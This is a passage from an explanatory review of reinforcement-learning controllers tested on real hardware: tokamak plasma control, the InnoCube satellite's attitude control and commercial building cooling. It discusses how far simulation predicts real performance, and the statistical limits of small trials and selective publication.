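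A simulator can rank policies correctly and still give the wrong success rate. In DREAM, simulated success was 7 to 14 percentage points below real success in all but one case. By contrast, *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found slightly higher scores in its learned simulator than on the robot. With an error of DREAM's size, a simulated failure rate of 20% would correspond to a real rate between 6% and 13%. Such an estimate may be good enough for choosing a policy, but it is too imprecise to show that a violation rate is below 1%.

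### Plasma control on TCV

Degrave and colleagues trained their networks entirely in simulation, then used them on TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne, without further tuning. Physicists stretch the plasma vertically to improve its confinement, but a stretched plasma is unstable and drifts up or down unless the coils push it back. Without control, deviations in the hardest case would grow at a rate of more than 1.4 kilohertz, or about 15% per control step, which is similar to the 20% per step in the running example.

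The simulator included delays, sensor noise and voltage offsets that the researchers had identified on the real machine. They also varied uncertain plasma properties, such as electrical resistance, between training runs. A run that broke an operating limit, such as the one on coil current, ended with a large penalty. Some power supplies on TCV can get stuck at zero output when the current changes direction. The researchers penalised currents near zero rather than model this fault in detail, and the network learned to raise the voltage when reversing a current.

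In each experiment, a conventional controller formed the plasma and then handed over to the network. In the first demonstration, the network controlled all 19 coils for about 0.9 seconds while the targets for the plasma's current, position and shape changed. The root-mean-square error was 0.62 kiloamperes for the current and 0.75 centimetres for the shape, well within the researchers' aims of 5 kiloamperes and 2 centimetres. In another experiment, the network held two separate plasmas in the vessel throughout the 200-millisecond test. Degrave and colleagues note that conventional methods could probably do this too, but with much more design work.

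These results show that the networks could control a real plasma, but errors from individual discharges (single runs of the machine) don't give a failure rate. The researchers tested repeatability with only two runs of one controller, one with extra heating and one without, and the controller behaved similarly in both before the heating began.

A follow-up study shows how simulation can favour the wrong controller. Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, changed the reward to demand a more accurate plasma shape. They compared the resulting controller with an updated controller without this change and with an older one, using one TCV discharge for each:

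| Controller | Shape error in simulation (cm) | Shape error on TCV (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Older | 0.688 | 1.209 |
| Updated | 0.350 | 0.698 |
| Updated, with stricter reward | 0.178 | 0.863 |

The stricter reward halved the error in simulation but raised it by 24% on the machine. Tracey and colleagues suggest that the plasma's resistance was near the edge of the range used in training and that the controller trained with the stricter reward was less robust to such values. Each controller was tested in only one discharge, so the difference could also come from ordinary variation between discharges.

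Another weakness was a steady error in the plasma current. A network that receives only the present measurements can't distinguish a small new error from one that has lasted half a second. Conventional controllers use integral action, which adds up past errors and increases the correction until the error disappears. Tracey and colleagues gave the network the average error so far as an additional input, which greatly reduced the steady error in simulation.

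### Later tokamak trials

Learned controllers have since run on other tokamaks. *High-Fidelity Data-Driven Dynamics Model for Reinforcement Learning-based Control in HL-3 Tokamak* (2024) trained a controller on a model learned from data. The learned controller held the plasma's position about as well as the conventional one and also controlled four measures of the plasma's shape, which the conventional one did not. The switch between controllers caused a brief fluctuation in the plasma current, which a trial without the switch would not show.

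In *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026) directly compare a learned controller with the PID controller in regular use, a PI controller that also responds to the error's rate of change. They first had to adjust their simulator, which tended towards large swings or loss of control for one recorded discharge in which the real plasma had only oscillated within bounds. The simulation matched the recording after they fitted one coefficient to that discharge and changed the noise.

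The learned controller took over in more than ten discharges and kept the plasma stable during the periods the researchers had set. For seven of them, Xing and colleagues compared the last 100 milliseconds under the PID controller with the first 100 milliseconds under the learned one. The average position error was typically 1 to 5 millimetres for both, but the learned controller used less coil voltage in all seven, as the simulation had predicted.

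The two controllers always ran in the same order, so a change in the plasma between the two periods could explain part of the difference. The learned controller also took over only plasmas that the PID controller had already held until 550 milliseconds into the discharge. In an earlier series of 251 discharges, 38% ended in a disruption (a sudden loss of the plasma), and loss of vertical control caused about three quarters of these. The trial can't show whether the learned controller would lower the disruption rate, because it excluded any discharge that failed before the handover.

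The seven-discharge comparison also stops at 650 milliseconds. In the one discharge that Xing and colleagues show in detail, the plasma current began to fall after that point, and the plasma drifted and oscillated more under the same learned controller. They attribute this to a growing mismatch between the plasma and the training model. The measured accuracy therefore applies to the steady part of the discharge, and would have been lower if the comparison had included the next 100 milliseconds.

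### A satellite in orbit

If a satellite's controller does nothing, the satellite keeps turning at nearly the same rate, whereas an elongated plasma is soon lost. Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025) took advantage of this in *LeLaR* to test a learned controller on InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram satellite launched in January 2025. The controller turns the satellite by speeding up or slowing down three reaction wheels. When a wheel accelerates in one direction, the satellite turns in the other.

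The researchers trained the network in simulation, with noise based on measurements from a ground model of the satellite in a vacuum chamber. They also varied the satellite's moment of inertia about each axis by up to 15%. On the satellite's small processor, the network took 38 milliseconds to calculate an action, well within the one second between actions.

Before the first test, the team tightened the safety limits. The wheels could accelerate by at most 50 revolutions per minute per second, compared with 336 in training, and their maximum speeds were far lower. On 30 October 2025, the network still turned the satellite to its target and settled there in 114 seconds. The researchers then trained the network further under the new limits, with the permitted acceleration raised to 100.

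A separate program monitored the wheels and the satellite's rotation. If a value exceeded its limit, the program would switch off the learned controller and leave the satellite to tumble. Tumbling was a safe fallback because InnoCube's solar panels would still supply enough power. The program never had to intervene, so the fallback didn't hide any failures in this trial.

In December, the researchers tested the retrained network on two series of manoeuvres and compared it with the satellite's default controller. A manoeuvre succeeded if the error on every axis stayed below 1 degree for at least 15 seconds:

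| Test | Learned controller | Default controller | Average settling time, learned, in orbit | Average settling time, learned, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same turn repeated | 7 of 7 | 3 of 7 | 66 s | 34 s |
| Different turns | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 87 s | 50 s |

The comparison favours the learned controller, because its training rewarded an error below 1 degree. The default controller's original tasks required an accuracy of only 17 degrees or worse, and its designers had not tuned it for precision. The default controller would have passed every manoeuvre if the limits had been 1.8 degrees in the first series and 2 degrees in the second. It also moved the wheels more smoothly, which could reduce wear over a long mission.

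The simulation predicted the final accuracy well, but the manoeuvres took on average almost twice as long in orbit as in simulation. One reason is that the wheels sometimes didn't respond for up to 20 seconds after the satellite switched them on. At low speeds they could also fail to respond to commands for several seconds. The simulator included neither fault. On the running example's plant, a dead time of 13 steps would be enough for a deviation of 0.1 to break the limit.

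The measured accuracy also depends on the satellite's own gyroscopes. The controller estimated the satellite's orientation by adding up their readings, and the researchers calculated the error from the same readings. If a gyroscope drifted slowly, the satellite would turn away from its target without the measured error increasing. An accurate independent sensor, such as a camera that tracks stars, would reveal the drift, but InnoCube has none. The combined readings of its sun sensors and magnetometer were not yet accurate enough to track its orientation continuously.

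### Cooling commercial buildings

A learned optimiser can hand control back to the existing controllers more easily, because those controllers are already running the equipment. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes live experiments at two sites by DeepMind and Google with Trane Technologies, a provider of building management systems. The learned system reduced energy use by about 9% at one site and 13% at the other.

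According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the 9% saving came from a university's chiller plant and the 13% saving from a mixed-use commercial building. The learned system recommended only set-points, which the existing controllers tracked. It ruled out actions it predicted to be unsafe and usually chose the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use. If no safe action remained, it returned control to the building's standard operating rules.

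The savings therefore come from both the learned system and its fallback. If the fallback ran for a quarter of the time and saved nothing, an overall saving of 9% would mean the learned system saved 12% while it was active. The share of time each one runs also matters for safety, because a learned system that often finds no safe action has not shown that it can run the building alone.

The safety check can be no more reliable than the predictions it uses. The simulated houses in an earlier section showed that a model can predict ordinary operation accurately and still predict poorly under a new controller's actions. Choosing the lowest predicted energy use also favours actions whose energy use the model underestimates, so the saving has to be measured. Measurements from the two controllers are difficult to compare because weather and occupancy change, and a building can't run under both controllers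 at the same time.

The survey describes the work as two field experiments rather than a lasting, widespread deployment. It also doesn't count Google's earlier data-centre cooling system as a confirmed use of reinforcement learning, because doing so would require a public primary source showing that the system was not a form of predictive control.

### Rare failures and unpublished trials

Even if the satellite's 13 successful manoeuvres were independent and typical of normal use, they would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 21%. For ten plasma discharges without a loss of control, the limit would be 26%. Longer trials provide more evidence, but an hour of steady operation may test the controller under only one kind of condition, so a few start-ups, shutdowns and sensor faults can reveal more than many such hours.

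The satellite experiments were limited to 15 minutes each for safety and to save power, and the plasma trials lasted a second or less, so none of them could show how a controller performs as equipment slowly wears. In full operation, engineers can look for wear by tracking how quickly deviations die out, since a worn actuator can slow the loop's response long before the system exceeds a limit. They also have to repeat earlier tests after replacing equipment or retraining the network, because either changes the loop.

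Published trials may be unrepresentative. Suppose a controller fails in half of its trials, and ten laboratories each test it three times. The chance that at least one laboratory sees three successes is 1 − (7/8)¹⁰, or 74%. If only laboratories with three successes publish, readers will see no failures.

Some projects never reach the final stage. Djebko and colleagues mention HOPAS, an earlier attempt to test a learned attitude controller on a European Space Agency satellite, in which the full learned loop ran only in simulation and on the ground. Such a project does not count as a failed flight, even if it didn't fly because of doubts about the controller. Readers can judge a success rate better if the researchers state in advance how many trials they will run, then report every one, including aborted runs and those in which the fallback took over.
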